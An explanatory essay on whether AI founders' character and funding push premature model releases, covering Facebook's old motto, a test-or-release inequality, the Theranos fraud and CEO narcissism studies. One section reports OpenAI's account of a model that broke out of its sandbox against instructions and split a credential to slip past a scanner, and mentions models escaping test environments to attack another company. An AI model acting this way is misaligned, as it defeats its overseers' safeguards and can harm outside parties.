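# Founders, funding and "move fast and break things" in AI companies

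## What is the worry about founders and "move fast and break things"?

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general AI models. Five matter most here. Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and gets its money from Microsoft, SoftBank and venture capital, which is money invested in young private companies in the expectation that a few very large successes will make up for many failures. Dario Amodei left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, which makes Claude, and he now runs it. Amazon and Google are among its biggest backers. Google, which makes Gemini, funds its AI work from its advertising business and does most of it in Google DeepMind, the laboratory that Demis Hassabis co-founded and still leads. Meta, formerly Facebook, also makes its money from advertising, and its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, still runs it. Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes Grok, and later merged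 it into his rocket company SpaceX, which had sold shares to the public by July 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI wars* column.

Critics of these companies say that the founders' character and the investors' interests push them to release powerful systems before the systems are safe. They usually bring up Facebook's old motto, "move fast and break things", and often Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, whom a jury convicted of fraud. In that form nobody can test the charge, because it runs several claims together:

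1. The founders of AI companies have unusual traits, such as an appetite for risk or great confidence in their own judgment.
2. Their investors reward speed.
3. Founders and investors between them produce a culture of releasing first and repairing later.
4. That culture changes safety decisions, meaning choices to test, delay, restrict, release, pause or withdraw an AI system because of the harm it might do.

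Most of the public argument is about founders' personalities, but safety decisions matter more. A founder can talk recklessly and still run a careful release process, and a company can refuse investors who press for speed. So even a lot of good evidence about a founder's personality does not establish that any model was released too early.

In *How to think about the AI gods*, a summary of the journalist Kevin Roose's portraits of three AI leaders, VandeHei (2026) claimed that knowing what drives each man helps explain his company's strategy. In this account, Amodei thinks he is building something like the atomic bomb and has to get there before reckless people do, while Altman wants to be the biggest and fastest "at almost any cost". Both men describe their own aims differently from this account. Umoh (2026) reported in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that Amodei published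 an essay in September 2026 arguing that companies must slow their most powerful models so that safety work can catch up, and that Altman argued for pacing development in an interview the same weekend.

The theory has trouble explaining Hassabis, whom VandeHei describes as a scientist who had to sprint in a race he never wanted. If that is right, he moved fast because of competition, and a different person in the same job would probably have done the same. Umoh pointed out that Amodei's proposed limits also depend on the whole industry agreeing to them. Competition is the main alternative to character and funding as an explanation, and any fair test has to separate the effects of all three.

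### Where the motto came from

"Move fast and break things" started as advice to programmers. When Fortune (2012) visited Facebook, it found posters all over the campus with the slogans "Move fast. Break things." and "Done is better than perfect". Engineers stayed up all night to mock up new features, and managers would scrap even the traditional profile page if someone had a better idea.

Facebook presented the phrase to investors in its *Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2012), filed with the US securities regulator on 1 February 2012, before it sold shares to the public. In a letter included in the filing, *Zuckerberg Letter to Shareholders in Advance of IPO*, Zuckerberg (2012) described a management style he called the Hacker Way. He wrote, in a passage reprinted by Tech.co, that hacking just meant building something quickly or testing the limits of what can be done. The motto appeared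 in a short paragraph on speed, which NBC Bay Area carried in full, along with the claim that "if you never break anything, you're probably not moving fast enough". Zuckerberg's reasoning was that most companies slow down too much as they grow because they fear mistakes more than they fear losing opportunities by moving too slowly.

At the time, the blogger Giff Constable picked out another line of the letter, in which Zuckerberg argued that Facebook would do better over the long term by quickly releasing small versions and learning from them than by trying to get everything right at once. AI companies now make nearly the same argument about their models. The idea wasn't new in 2012 either. VentureBeat traced the letter's ideas to principles that programmers had long shared and compared them with Eric Ries's book *The Lean Startup*. But it was unusual to find them in a securities filing,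 and Tech.co noted that Zuckerberg controlled a majority of the votes, so people who bought the shares could not outvote him.

The "things" were mostly software, and sometimes the company's own position. In *Move Fast, Break Things Explained*, Andrew Bosworth, a long-serving Facebook executive, compared the company to a hiker who has climbed the nearest hill and has to go down into the valley to reach the higher mountains beyond. When Facebook was for college students only, opening it to everyone meant risking the users it already had. He thinks the company was right to retire the slogan because people so often misunderstood it. In *Safer, Not Later*, an essay for lay readers, the programmer Glyph (2023) doesn't want to excuse Facebook but agrees that, to engineers of that period, the old motto was supposed to mean roughly the same thing as the duller one that replaced it.

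Zuckerberg announced that later version, "move fast with stable infra" (short for infrastructure), on 30 April 2014 at Facebook's conference for outside developers. In the transcript published by The Singju Post, he explained that the company had been willing to tolerate a few bugs for the sake of speed, but had found that stopping to fix them took more time than the haste had saved. The Next Web (2014) reported that Facebook also promised to keep its core programming interfaces stable for two years and to fix major bugs within 48 hours. The company had a commercial reason for the change, too. BuzzFeed News' *Facebook's "Move Fast, Break Things" Era Is Over* described a public company worth more than $100 billion that needed developers to build on its platform, and developers dislike it when their apps stop working.

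Facebook gave up the motto because following it slowed the company down. When Zuckerberg explained the change in 2014, he talked about engineers' time and developers' apps, not harm to the public. Critics who now apply the phrase to AI extend "things" from software to people. That may be fair, but it needs its own argument, which depends on how severe the damage is and how long it lasts.

### When releasing first makes sense

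A company with a product ready for release could first spend some days testing it. Testing would delay whatever good the product does. But if the company releases the product immediately and it has a fault, the fault will cause harm until somebody notices and repairs it, and some of that harm may be irreversible.

Let *b* be the benefit lost for each day of waiting and *w* the number of days of testing, so that waiting costs *b* × *w*. Let *r* be the harm per day from the fault, *d* the days it takes to detect, *f* the days it then takes to fix, and *I* any irreversible harm. The total harm is *r*(*d* + *f*) + *I*. Testing catches only part of that, so let *q* be the share of the harm that testing would prevent. Releasing first is the better choice if

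*b* × *w* > *q* × (*r*(*d* + *f*) + *I*).

Two invented cases, with every other number the same, show how much depends on the time it takes to find and fix a fault. In the first, an update to a social network breaks photo uploads, and the company notices and repairs the fault within a day. In the second, a blood test gives wrong results, and the fault takes 310 days to find and fix.

| | Broken photo upload | Faulty blood test |
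|---|---|---|
| Benefit lost per day of waiting (*b*) | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Days of testing (*w*) | 14 | 14 |
| Share of harm that testing prevents (*q*) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Harm per day (*r*) | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Days to detect and fix (*d* + *f*) | 1 | 310 |
| Irreversible harm (*I*) | $0 | $0 |
| **Cost of waiting** | **$280,000** | **$280,000** |
| **Harm that testing would prevent** | **$8,000** | **$2,480,000** |

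On these figures, the social network should release and the blood-testing company should test. Two weeks of testing is justified if a fault would take more than 35 days to find and fix. The motto was reasonable for a product like Facebook in 2014, which was well below that threshold. If its engineers spotted a bug at once and fixed it within the promised 48 hours, the bug would do $16,000 of preventable harm on this scale, while waiting would cost $280,000.

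Irreversible harm alone can reverse the result. If the photo fault also did more than $340,000 of permanent damage, for example by deleting people's only copies of their pictures, testing would be the better choice even if the repair took one day.

There are two complications. The first is that the inequality assumes there is a fault, but a real company usually doesn't know whether there is one, so it has to multiply the right-hand side by the chance of a fault. If the blood test had less than about an 11 percent chance of being faulty, releasing it first would be the better choice on paper.

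The other is the question of who bears the losses. The company collects much of the benefit of an early release, while patients, users or strangers may suffer most of the harm. Imagine that the blood-testing company expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage, through refunds and lawsuits. Its share of the preventable harm is $248,000, less than the $280,000 it would lose by waiting, so it releases the faulty test. This can happen even if nobody involved is a bad person. A founder who plays down the chance of a fault, or investors who make each day's delay more expensive, would push the company further towards release.

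### Why critics put AI with the blood test

A year after ChatGPT's launch, De Saint Laurent and Glăveanu, two academics at Irish universities, challenged the assumption that a company can quickly repair whatever it breaks. They argue that noticing a problem is far from knowing its cause. Their main example is software that American courts used to help decide which defendants to release before trial. It was meant to curb racial bias among judges, but instead fewer Black defendants were released. The long delay was in *f*, the time to fix. Engineers kept releasing new versions that didn't work, and it took until 2019, 17 years after the software was introduced, for a researcher to trace the problem to the judges, who were more likely to overrule the software when its advice clashed with their stereotypes.

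They also describe the Dutch welfare system, which relied on fraud-detection algorithms that treated ethnic origin and nationality as important signs of risk. It took years for the scale of the problem to become clear, and by then officials had demanded hundreds of thousands of euros from people over a simple mistake on a form. Some of those people took their own lives. For their families, no later repair can undo the harm, which is what *I* stands for. The two academics add that other people always have to deal with the damage, so the company's calculation leaves out most of the harm.

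These cases are serious, but they aren't very close comparisons. Public authorities ran both systems, and neither was anything like a chatbot. The bail example also counts against the critics on one point. If the fault lay in how judges reacted to the software, two weeks of laboratory testing would have been very unlikely to find it, and *q* was close to zero. The problem emerged only when judges used the software in real courtrooms.

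The better evidence for a large *I* comes from how developers distribute models. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it. Other developers publish the weights, the numbers that make a model work, and anyone can then keep a copy. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, warned in 2026 that policymakers may have no way to fix problems once an open model is released. Third Way, an American think tank that wants mandatory vetting before launch, cites the risk of catastrophic and possibly irreversible harm if a dangerous model reaches the market. Umoh reported that Altman himself acknowledges that AI could escape human control. If the inequality includes a loss on that scale, even at a low probability, no plausible daily benefit makes up for it.

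### The case for releasing early

OpenAI's answer is iterative deployment, which means releasing successive models to the public early so that problems are found while they are still small. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, explains that the company used to expect artificial general intelligence, a system that can do intellectual work about as well as a person, to arrive in one jump. That would leave no chance to practise, so extreme caution with each system made sense, and OpenAI at first held back GPT-2, one of its early language models, for this reason. The company now expects a series of gradually more useful systems. It argues that the way to make the next one safe is therefore to learn from the current one, and that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". An earlier OpenAI statement added that society needs time to adjust to more capable AI.

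OpenAI mostly disputes *q* in the inequality. It holds that tests before release miss much of what goes wrong, so waiting adds less safety than it appears to. It also holds that experience with today's model shortens *d* and *f* for the next one, a benefit that a calculation about a single product leaves out.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published in July 2026, provides some evidence for this. The company had given some staff access to a model built to work unattended for very long periods. Staff told it to post the results of one task only to Slack, the company's messaging system. The model instead followed the task's published instructions, spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain it, and posted the results on a public website. In another task, a scanner blocked the model after detecting a login credential.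 The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later, so the scanner never detected the whole credential. OpenAI's existing tests had caught none of this behaviour. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

That supports a low *q*, although the account is OpenAI's own. It is weaker support for releasing to the public, because the company could react quickly only in a trial that was internal, small and closely watched. Other details support the critics. A model that learns what a scanner misses makes *d* longer. The leak was harmless and OpenAI soon closed the public posting, but the company could not undo the leak, because other people had already seen the method and used it in their own entries to a public contest.

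Miles Brundage, who used to head policy research at OpenAI, objected to the 2025 statement on different grounds. According to Fortune (2025), he argued that it tilts the company towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. His complaint is about the burden of proof when *r* and *I* are unknown. The text partly supports his reading, but OpenAI also wrote there that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, and that some future model's risks may be unacceptable even relative to its benefits. In that case, it might restrict the model to trusted users, or keep it back and release only tools developed with it. The blogger Zvi took a similar view in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He thought the document was strong if one grants its assumptions, but he strongly disagreed with several of them.

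Some writers on technology policy offer a more general defence. In *Permissionless Innovation*, the analyst Adam Thierer (2016) argued that people should be free to try new technologies by default, that problems "can be addressed later", and that anyone who wants restrictions in advance must justify them. His favourite example is the internet, where commercial use was banned until the early 1990s. A 1982 Massachusetts Institute of Technology handbook warned students that sending email for profit over the internet's forerunner was illegal. Nobody could see what benefits the ban was blocking until the government lifted it. So Thierer thinks people set *b* far too low, because they can't see the benefits they lose by waiting. With AI, some of those benefits are medical. Thierer (2024) told a congressional committee that AI was already helping doctors catch cancers, strokes and sepsis early.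 Reason, a libertarian magazine, quotes the companion argument that making trials costly lets existing hazards go on doing harm.

Thierer also disputes how likely the worst cases are, and he thinks lasting harm is limited because people adapt to new technology better than critics expect. But he told the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview* that he accepts precaution when a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". In an interview with Jared Meyer, his example of a compelling case for restriction was a drug with dangerous side-effects. He would presumably want the blood test tested too. He objects to putting AI in general in the same category, and he doubts that a more powerful system is necessarily more dangerous. Even so, Thierer (2025) proposed that federal standards bodies, rather than individual states, should oversee the safety and security of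 frontier models.

The incidents of summer 2026 have not settled this. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got out of their test environments, in OpenAI's case to attack the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and Senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause in AI development. Londoño (2026), in *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, replied for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the right response was to build better test environments, and that a pause would let attackers catch up with defenders. His point about the harm a delay could do is reasonable, but the incidents are uncomfortable for both sides because the harm came during testing. The inequality counts no harm from a day of testing, which is no longer a safe assumption for the newest models.

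Thierer's principle covers only what governments should require, a limit his allies tend to overlook. A company can still choose to wait when no law compels it to, and Thierer himself says that not every sound ethical rule should become a law. In the United States, that choice still rests largely with the companies. An executive order of June 2026 set up a federal review of unreleased frontier models, up to 30 days before trusted partners get them, but the Federation of American Scientists notes that the review is voluntary and that the order rules out mandatory licensing. The people who estimate *b*, *r* and *I* before a launch are therefore mostly the founders, their staff, and any board members or investors who can overrule them.

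## What happened at Theranos, and how far does the comparison with AI companies hold?

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003, when she was 19, and ran it until 2018. She promised blood tests that needed only a few drops from a fingertip instead of a needle in the arm. Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, her boyfriend for most of those years, joined in 2009. He later became president and oversaw the laboratory that tested patients' blood. A federal appeals court upheld both their fraud convictions in *USA v. Holmes*, where Judge Nguyen (2025) set out the evidence against them. Whether AI founders can fairly be compared with Holmes depends on the details of that evidence.

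### What the device could do

Theranos spent its first ten years in what Holmes called "stealth mode", according to the grand jury's July 2020 indictment, included in *Appendix* (2026), a set of documents on file at the US Supreme Court. That period ended in September 2013, when the company announced that it would open testing centres inside Walgreens pharmacies. Holmes told The Wall Street Journal that month that Theranos could run any combination of tests from one small sample.

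Theranos developed 300 kinds of test for small samples, but staff only ever ran 12 of them on the company's own machine, the Edison. For other tests, they used standard laboratory machines from other manufacturers, and Theranos had modified some of these machines.

Even those 12 were unreliable. Erika Cheung, who joined the laboratory straight from university, ran its quality controls, in which a technician tests a sample whose true value is known and checks that the machine's result is close enough. She estimated that about one in four failed. Staff did not use a machine on patients after it had failed, but this was a weak safeguard. If each machine has a one-in-four chance of failing, a technician who tries a second machine whenever the first one fails will get a pass 15 times out of 16, even if something is wrong with the whole system.

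Finger-prick samples were part of the problem. Adam Rosendorff, a former laboratory director, testified that red blood cells burst more often in these samples than in blood from a vein, and that their contents interfere with the measurement. Regulators also require proficiency tests as a neutral check on a laboratory's accuracy. Mark Pandori, another former director, said Theranos staff ran these tests on other companies' machines but ran patients' samples on Theranos machines. When staff ran the same tests on both, the results differed widely.

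Important visitors, including investors, saw none of this. Theranos would put a guest in a room with one of its machines and let them believe it was analysing their blood. The machine was actually running a "null protocol", which made it appear to work without testing anything, while staff secretly ran some of the samples on ordinary equipment.

### What investors heard about the money

Theranos had no revenue in 2012 or 2013 and lost $149 million over the two years. In November 2013 Balwani told Holmes that the company had $15 million left and was spending up to $2 million a week. At that rate, the money would have lasted about seven weeks. Theranos had just launched its tests at Walgreens and was selling shares to new investors.

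The table compares what Holmes and Balwani told investors with what came out later. The revenue figures in the first row come from the indictment, and the rest is evidence Nguyen summarised.

| What investors heard | What prosecutors and witnesses said was true |
|---|---|
| Revenue would pass $100 million in 2014 and reach about $1 billion in 2015 | Roughly a few hundred thousand dollars in 2014 and 2015 |
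| The Department of Defense had already brought in $200 million | Theranos had no revenue at all in 2012 and 2013 |
| The armed forces were using the device in the field | They never used it on the battlefield or in a medical aircraft |
| Theranos tested patients' blood only on its own machines | It also used other manufacturers' machines |
| Drug companies had validated the technology | Holmes had put their logos on the reports herself |
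| The partnership with Walgreens was growing | Walgreens had reduced the number of stores that would offer the tests |

The shortage of cash supports part of the critics' theory, because a company with seven weeks of money left has a strong reason to exaggerate and keep selling. But this pressure was simpler than the one critics usually describe. Theranos needed investors' money, and Holmes and Balwani misled them to get it. Nothing in this evidence suggests that impatient investors demanded a launch.

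### How the company kept its secret

Many people were in a position to find out that the Edison didn't work, and Theranos stopped each group of them in a different way.

The first group was the staff. John Carreyrou, the Wall Street Journal reporter who broke the story, writes in *Bad Blood* (2018) that Holmes kept the engineers who built the machine apart from the chemists who designed the tests. A chemist with a bad result therefore had trouble finding out whether the chemistry or the machine had caused it. Employees also signed confidentiality agreements, which made it risky to raise concerns outside the company. Nguyen writes that when laboratory staff complained directly to Holmes and Balwani, the two dismissed the complaints or blamed something other than the device.

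Business partners could ask harder questions but didn't get proper answers. A representative of the drug company Pfizer testified that he found Theranos's replies to his technical questions evasive, and the two companies did no meaningful business after 2008. Holmes nevertheless put Pfizer's logo on a favourable report and told Walgreens that such reports were independent validation by the drug companies. She admitted at trial to adding the logos.

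The board of directors was full of famous people who knew little about laboratories, including two former secretaries of state, Henry Kissinger and George Shultz, and the general James Mattis. The board also had little power over Holmes. Carreyrou reports that her super-voting shares carried a hundred votes each, which gave her more than 99 percent of the votes.

That left scientists, who would normally have judged the technology from published data. In February 2015 John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor who studies the reliability of medical research, pointed out in the medical journal *JAMA* that there were hardly any. He had found plenty about Theranos in newspapers and business magazines but nothing of substance in peer-reviewed journals. He called this "stealth research" and complained, eight months before the scandal broke, that nobody outside the company could tell whether the device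 worked. He did not claim that it was a fake.

Theranos was an extreme case, but it was not the only valuable health company that published little. In 2019 Ioannidis, with Ioana Cristea and Eli Cahan, looked at 47 health start-ups that had been valued at $1 billion or more. Together they had published 425 papers, nearly half of them from two companies, 23andMe and Adaptive Biotechnologies. A count of papers is a crude measure, because some of these companies sold insurance or software and had less to prove in a journal than a maker of blood tests, and a company with no papers may still have a good product. But the count shows that investors were willing to value health companies at a billion dollars without much public science.

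### How the secret came out

Junior employees broke the secrecy. Cheung and her colleague Tyler Shultz, George Shultz's grandson, raised the failures with management and resigned in 2014. Tyler Shultz also told his grandfather, who sided with Holmes. Both employees later talked to Carreyrou, and the company's lawyers threatened them with legal action. By Carreyrou's account, the Shultz family spent more than $400,000 on lawyers.

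The Journal published Carreyrou's first article in October 2015. Rupert Murdoch, whose company owns the paper, had personally invested more than $100 million in Theranos. According to Carreyrou, Holmes asked Murdoch to stop the story and he refused.

Cheung had meanwhile written to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which oversees blood laboratories. Its inspectors arrived unannounced in late 2015 and concluded that the laboratory's failings put patients' health in "immediate jeopardy". Holmes hired a new laboratory director, Kingshuk Das, to respond. He reviewed the records for 2014 and 2015 and found that every result from the Edison might have affected a patient. He told Holmes that the machines seemed not to have worked "from the very beginning", and she blamed how the laboratory had run its controls. Theranos eventually voided all the Edison's results. In 2016 health regulators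 banned Holmes from running a laboratory for two years, and in September 2018 the company announced that it would dissolve, as El Comercio's *Por qué Elizabeth Holmes, la estafadora del documental 'You Can See Everything'* recounts.

The hypothetical blood test in the earlier inequality took 310 days to find and fix. At Theranos, about two years passed between the Walgreens launch and the inspection. The people running the quality controls had noticed the fault much sooner, but Holmes and Balwani rejected what staff told them, and nobody else with the power to stop the tests knew. A company can therefore be very good at detecting faults and still leave them in place for years, because in practice *d* is the time until someone willing and able to act learns of the fault.

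### The verdict and what has happened since

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of investments, made the first official accusation of fraud. In March 2018 it accused Theranos, Holmes and Balwani of raising more than $700 million by deceiving investors (*Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud*, 2018). In a settlement, Holmes agreed to give up her majority of the votes. She also agreed to pay a $500,000 penalty, return 18.9 million shares and not serve as an officer or director of a public company for ten years, according to Korosec's *Theranos CEO Elizabeth Holmes Charged With Massive Fraud By SEC* (2018). She did not admit or deny wrongdoing, according to The Guardian's *Theranos and its founder Elizabeth Holmes charged with 'massive fraud'* (2018).

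The criminal case went to trial in late 2021. Holmes and Balwani faced the same twelve counts, seven about investors and five about patients. Holmes's jury convicted her on four investor counts, one of conspiracy and three of wire fraud, which is fraud carried out by electronic means, in this case bank transfers. The jury could not agree on the other three investor counts, which concerned people who had bought shares in late 2013. The government dropped one patient count during the trial, and the jury acquitted her on the remaining four. A different jury convicted Balwani on all twelve counts.

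The jury acquitted Holmes of defrauding patients, which people often leave out when they bring her up in arguments about safety. The acquittals don't show that the tests were harmless, because a founder can endanger people without defrauding them. One patient testified that Theranos had told her she was HIV-positive when she wasn't, and another received wrong results about her pregnancy.

Judge Edward Davila sentenced Holmes in November 2022 to 11 years and 3 months in prison. Balwani got 12 years and 11 months. Davila later ordered them to repay a total of $452 million, including $54.5 million to Walgreens and the supermarket chain Safeway. The appeals court upheld the convictions, sentences and repayment order in February 2025. It agreed with the defendants that some former employees had given expert opinions without the usual checks, but held that this made no difference because there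 was so much other evidence. The court then refused to rehear Holmes's case, so she could appeal only to the Supreme Court, according to ABC7 News' *Court denies ex-Theranos CEO Elizabeth Holmes' petition to have fraud conviction appeal*.

In March 2026 Judge Davila cut Holmes's sentence by a year, to ten and a quarter years. A new sentencing rule allowed this for offenders who had not personally caused "substantial financial hardship", which he decided depends on how badly each victim suffered, not on the total lost. *Theranos Fraudster Elizabeth Holmes' Sentence Reduced by 1 Year* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes his order at length. Neither the prosecutors nor the probation office could name an investor whom the fraud had left in such hardship, although one investor said he had lost nearly 15 percent of his wealth. Davila added that the reduction "does not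 diminish the enormity of Holmes's crimes".

As of December 2026, Holmes is still in federal prison in Texas. She is reportedly due to move to a halfway house in August 2027 (Faheid, 2026, *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year*) and to be released on 22 February 2030 (Hindustan Times, 2026, *Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes will soon move to halfway house*). She has asked President Trump to commute her sentence, and the request was still pending in January 2026 (Fox Business, *Disgraced Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump to commute sentence*).

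Holmes denies that she did anything wrong. Her partner, Billy Evans, made her case again in a Thanksgiving message, which Sultan reprinted in *Elizabeth Holmes' Partner Billy Evans Challenges Her Continued Imprisonment in Thanksgiving Plea*. Evans correctly said that she was acquitted on the patient counts and that investors did not suffer hardship, but neither point affects her four convictions.

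### Was venture capital to blame?

The investors in the two share sales had promised in writing that they could afford to lose everything they put in. That promise helped Holmes in 2026, and it may also help explain how she raised the money, since people who can afford a total loss have less reason to check what they are buying. The patients at Walgreens, who bore the medical risk, had made no such promise.

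Much of the money came from very rich families. According to court documents that The Wall Street Journal reported on in 2018, the Walton family, heirs to Walmart, invested about $150 million and Murdoch about $120 million. The DeVos family and the Cox family, which owns a media business, each invested about $100 million. *Elizabeth Holmes asks President Donald Trump to let her out of prison* (Duffy and Gold, 2026) puts the total Theranos raised at $945 million, so these four families supplied about half of it, or $470 million.

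Partner Fund Management, a hedge fund, put in about $96 million, or a tenth of the total. Holmes deceived it even though it had a team of healthcare specialists. Venture capital firms such as Draper Fisher Jurvetson helped her get started, but with much smaller amounts. The three wire fraud convictions concerned money from the hedge fund, the DeVos family and a lawyer named Daniel Mosley, none of them a venture capital firm.

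Some professional investors turned Holmes down. In *Bad Blood*, she walks out of a meeting with MedVenture Associates, a medical technology fund, after its partners press her on how the system works. Bill Maris, who then ran Google's venture fund, told Business Insider in 2015 that his team had considered investing and had sent somebody to Walgreens for a blood test, where the staff wanted blood from a vein. Walgreens had noticed the same thing across its stores, which was one reason it scaled back its plans.

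Venture capital funds refuse most of the companies they look at, so two refusals don't prove that the industry saw through Holmes. The check that the Google fund ran on Theranos is more informative, because an investor with no laboratory training could have done it in an afternoon.

Theranos's later investors were at fault for handing over large sums without finding out which machine did the tests, and for accepting a company in which the founder held nearly all the votes. The events at Theranos don't fit the idea that venture capitalists pushed a reluctant founder to launch too soon. The later investors' lack of checking is a real criticism of how people fund start-ups, but it doesn't show whether investors' demands for growth make a company less careful, which is the more important question for AI.

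### Fraud, recklessness and over-optimism

Critics of AI founders tend to use Holmes's name for three different kinds of behaviour. Fraud means knowingly making a false statement, normally about the present or the past, to get something, usually money. Recklessness means knowing that an action could seriously hurt others and doing it anyway without a good enough reason. Over-optimism means sincerely believing that things will go better than the evidence suggests.

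Holmes's case has elements of all three. Her hope that a drop of blood would one day be enough for any test may have been sincere over-optimism, and many honest inventors have had similar hopes and failed. Pushing laboratory staff to run more tests on the Edison after they had warned that it was inaccurate looks reckless towards patients. Holmes also told investors that Theranos tested patients only on its own machines, a claim about its current practice that she knew was false.

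A statement about the future can still be fraudulent, such as a forecast of $100 million in revenue from someone who knows that the business earns almost nothing and has no prospect of earning more. US courts also often treat extreme recklessness about the truth as enough for civil liability in securities cases, which blurs the line between recklessness and fraud. Even so, the distinction between the two is a useful test for AI. A founder who predicts that AI will cure most diseases within ten years may be badly wrong, but calling that fraud would require evidence that the founder doesn't believe it. Releasing a model despite serious warnings could be reckless, but a fraud case would need a statement of fact that was false when the founder made it, such as a claim to have run a safety test that never took place.

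If prosecutors are right, a shopping app called Nate fits the Theranos pattern of fraud. In April 2025 the US attorney's office in Manhattan charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud. Nate offered to complete a purchase on any shopping website with a single tap, and Saniger raised more than $40 million after telling investors that AI did the work. According to the indictment, Nate's software completed effectively none of the purchases by itself, and hundreds of contractors in a call centre in the Philippines filled in the orders by hand. Prosecutors also accused Saniger of restricting access to the real automation rate and telling employees it was a trade secret. These are allegations, and an indictment is not a finding of guilt.

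If the allegations are true, Nate resembled Theranos very closely, in that the customer saw a machine at work while somebody else did the job out of sight, and the founder knew the real number. But Nate was a small company with a shopping app. It did not train frontier models, its alleged victims were investors, and no safety decision was involved. If prosecutors prove their case, it will be good evidence that AI founders can commit old-fashioned fraud, but it offers very little evidence about how OpenAI or Google decides when a model is safe to release.

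### How frontier AI companies compare

The comparison is weakest on whether outsiders can check that the product works. Anyone with an internet connection can give a released chatbot problems they already know the answers to and publish the results. A Theranos patient at Walgreens got a printed number and could not tell which machine had produced it.

Outsiders did manage one useful test of Theranos. In 2015, researchers from Mount Sinai in New York tested the service as customers, because they could not get access to the device itself. They sent 60 healthy volunteers to Theranos and to two large laboratory companies, and found that Theranos reported abnormal results 1.6 times as often as the other two. They published in 2016, after the scandal had broken.

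This sort of checking can be much faster with AI. In April 2025 Meta advertised a high score for its Llama 4 model on LMArena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. Within days people noticed that Meta had entered a version tuned for conversation and released a different one. Meta had mentioned this in small print, but LMArena responded that the company should have made the difference clearer. This resembles Theranos's practice of running proficiency tests on one machine and patients' samples on another, but outsiders noticed Meta's substitution quickly because they could download the released model and compare the two.

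They cannot do that with a model that a company hasn't released. They also can't see which internal tests a company ran, whether it left out bad results, or how many of its staff and computers actually work on safety. When OpenAI described how a model had got out of its sandbox in 2026, readers had to rely on the company's own account. Much like Ioannidis in early 2015, the public has many announcements on these matters and little to check them against. The announcements may still be true, and AI companies publish far more research than Theranos did.

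Another difference, which gets less attention, is that Holmes lied about a machine that could do too little, while people who worry about frontier AI mostly fear systems that can do too much, for example by breaking into other companies' computers. A frontier company with something to hide would therefore probably understate what its model can do, or exaggerate how thoroughly the model has been tested. Millions of satisfied customers are good evidence that a chatbot is useful, which Theranos could never have offered for the Edison. But they would not expose this kind of lie, because a useful model can also be dangerous.

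The comparison is more worrying on regulation. Theranos had a hand-picked board, confidential data and aggressive lawyers, but it could not keep federal inspectors out of its laboratory, because they had the legal right to arrive unannounced and read the quality-control records. American AI companies face nothing comparable before they release a model, since the federal review that began in 2026 is voluntary. A whistleblower like Erika Cheung at a frontier AI company could go to a journalist or a politician, but no inspector would have a routine right to come and look at the test results.

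The case is also a poor guide to founders' character, because people chose it as an example after it had gone wrong. Before 2015 many observers admired the traits they later treated as warning signs. Korosec recalls that admirers compared Holmes to Steve Jobs, and Time magazine named her one of the world's most influential people in the year of Carreyrou's first article. Other founders have been just as secretive and sure of themselves, and their products worked. To learn how often bold and secretive founders lead companies into danger, researchers need to study many chief executives, including those whose companies turned out fine.

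## Does a chief executive's character change what a company does?

Few chief executives would take a personality test for a researcher, and fewer would answer candidly, so researchers who study them in large numbers look for signs of personality in public records. Arijit Chatterjee and Donald Hambrick did this in *It's all about me* (2007), a study of narcissism among 111 chief executives of computer hardware and software companies between 1992 and 2004. Narcissism in this research is a trait that everyone has to some degree, not a medical diagnosis. People score high if they have an inflated view of themselves and want others to keep confirming it.

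### Scoring narcissism without an interview

Chatterjee and Hambrick combined five indicators. Three were how prominent the chief executive's photograph was in the annual report, how often the company's press releases named the chief executive, and how often the chief executive used words like "I" and "my" in interviews. The other two compared the chief executive's cash pay and non-cash pay with those of the second-highest-paid executive.

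Companies whose leaders scored high on narcissism changed strategy more often and made more and larger acquisitions. Their results varied more, with bigger wins and bigger losses, but on average they performed no better or worse than other companies. The two researchers said in a Penn State announcement, *New study measures narcissistic CEOs' effect on corporate strategy, performance* (2007), that narcissistic leaders "gravitate to bold and highly visible choices", while other leaders tend to refine what the company already does.

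An investor with shares in a hundred companies can tolerate wide swings in their results, because the wins make up for the losses. But if one company's gamble does permanent damage to the public (*I* in the earlier inequality), another company's success won't undo it. A trait that leaves average profits unchanged could therefore still make serious accidents more common. Chatterjee and Hambrick measured financial results, not accidents, so their findings are only a reason to study safety directly.

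Chatterjee and Hambrick (2011), in *Executive Personality, Capability Cues, and Risk Taking*, reported two checks on whether indicators such as a photograph and a pay figure can measure personality. Chief executives who moved to another company kept much the same score, while successive leaders of one company scored very differently, so the index seems to measure the person more than the company. The researchers had also asked experienced securities analysts to rate 40 of the executives, and the ratings correlated with the index at 0.82, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That is a strong correlation, although the analysts may partly have been reacting to the same publicity. By 2011 the researchers had dropped the count of pronouns, because interviews had become so formulaic that it no longer matched the other indicators.

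The 2011 paper also gives little support to the idea that vain leaders take more risks. In a sample of 152 chief executives, narcissism had a correlation of only 0.13 with spending on acquisitions, research and equipment. It had no significant effect of its own once the researchers controlled for company size, the previous year's spending and other factors. Most executives spent more after a good year and less after a bad one, but the more narcissistic ones responded less to results, and more to praise in the press, than the others did. If AI founders are similar, flattering coverage could affect their decisions as much as their temperament does.

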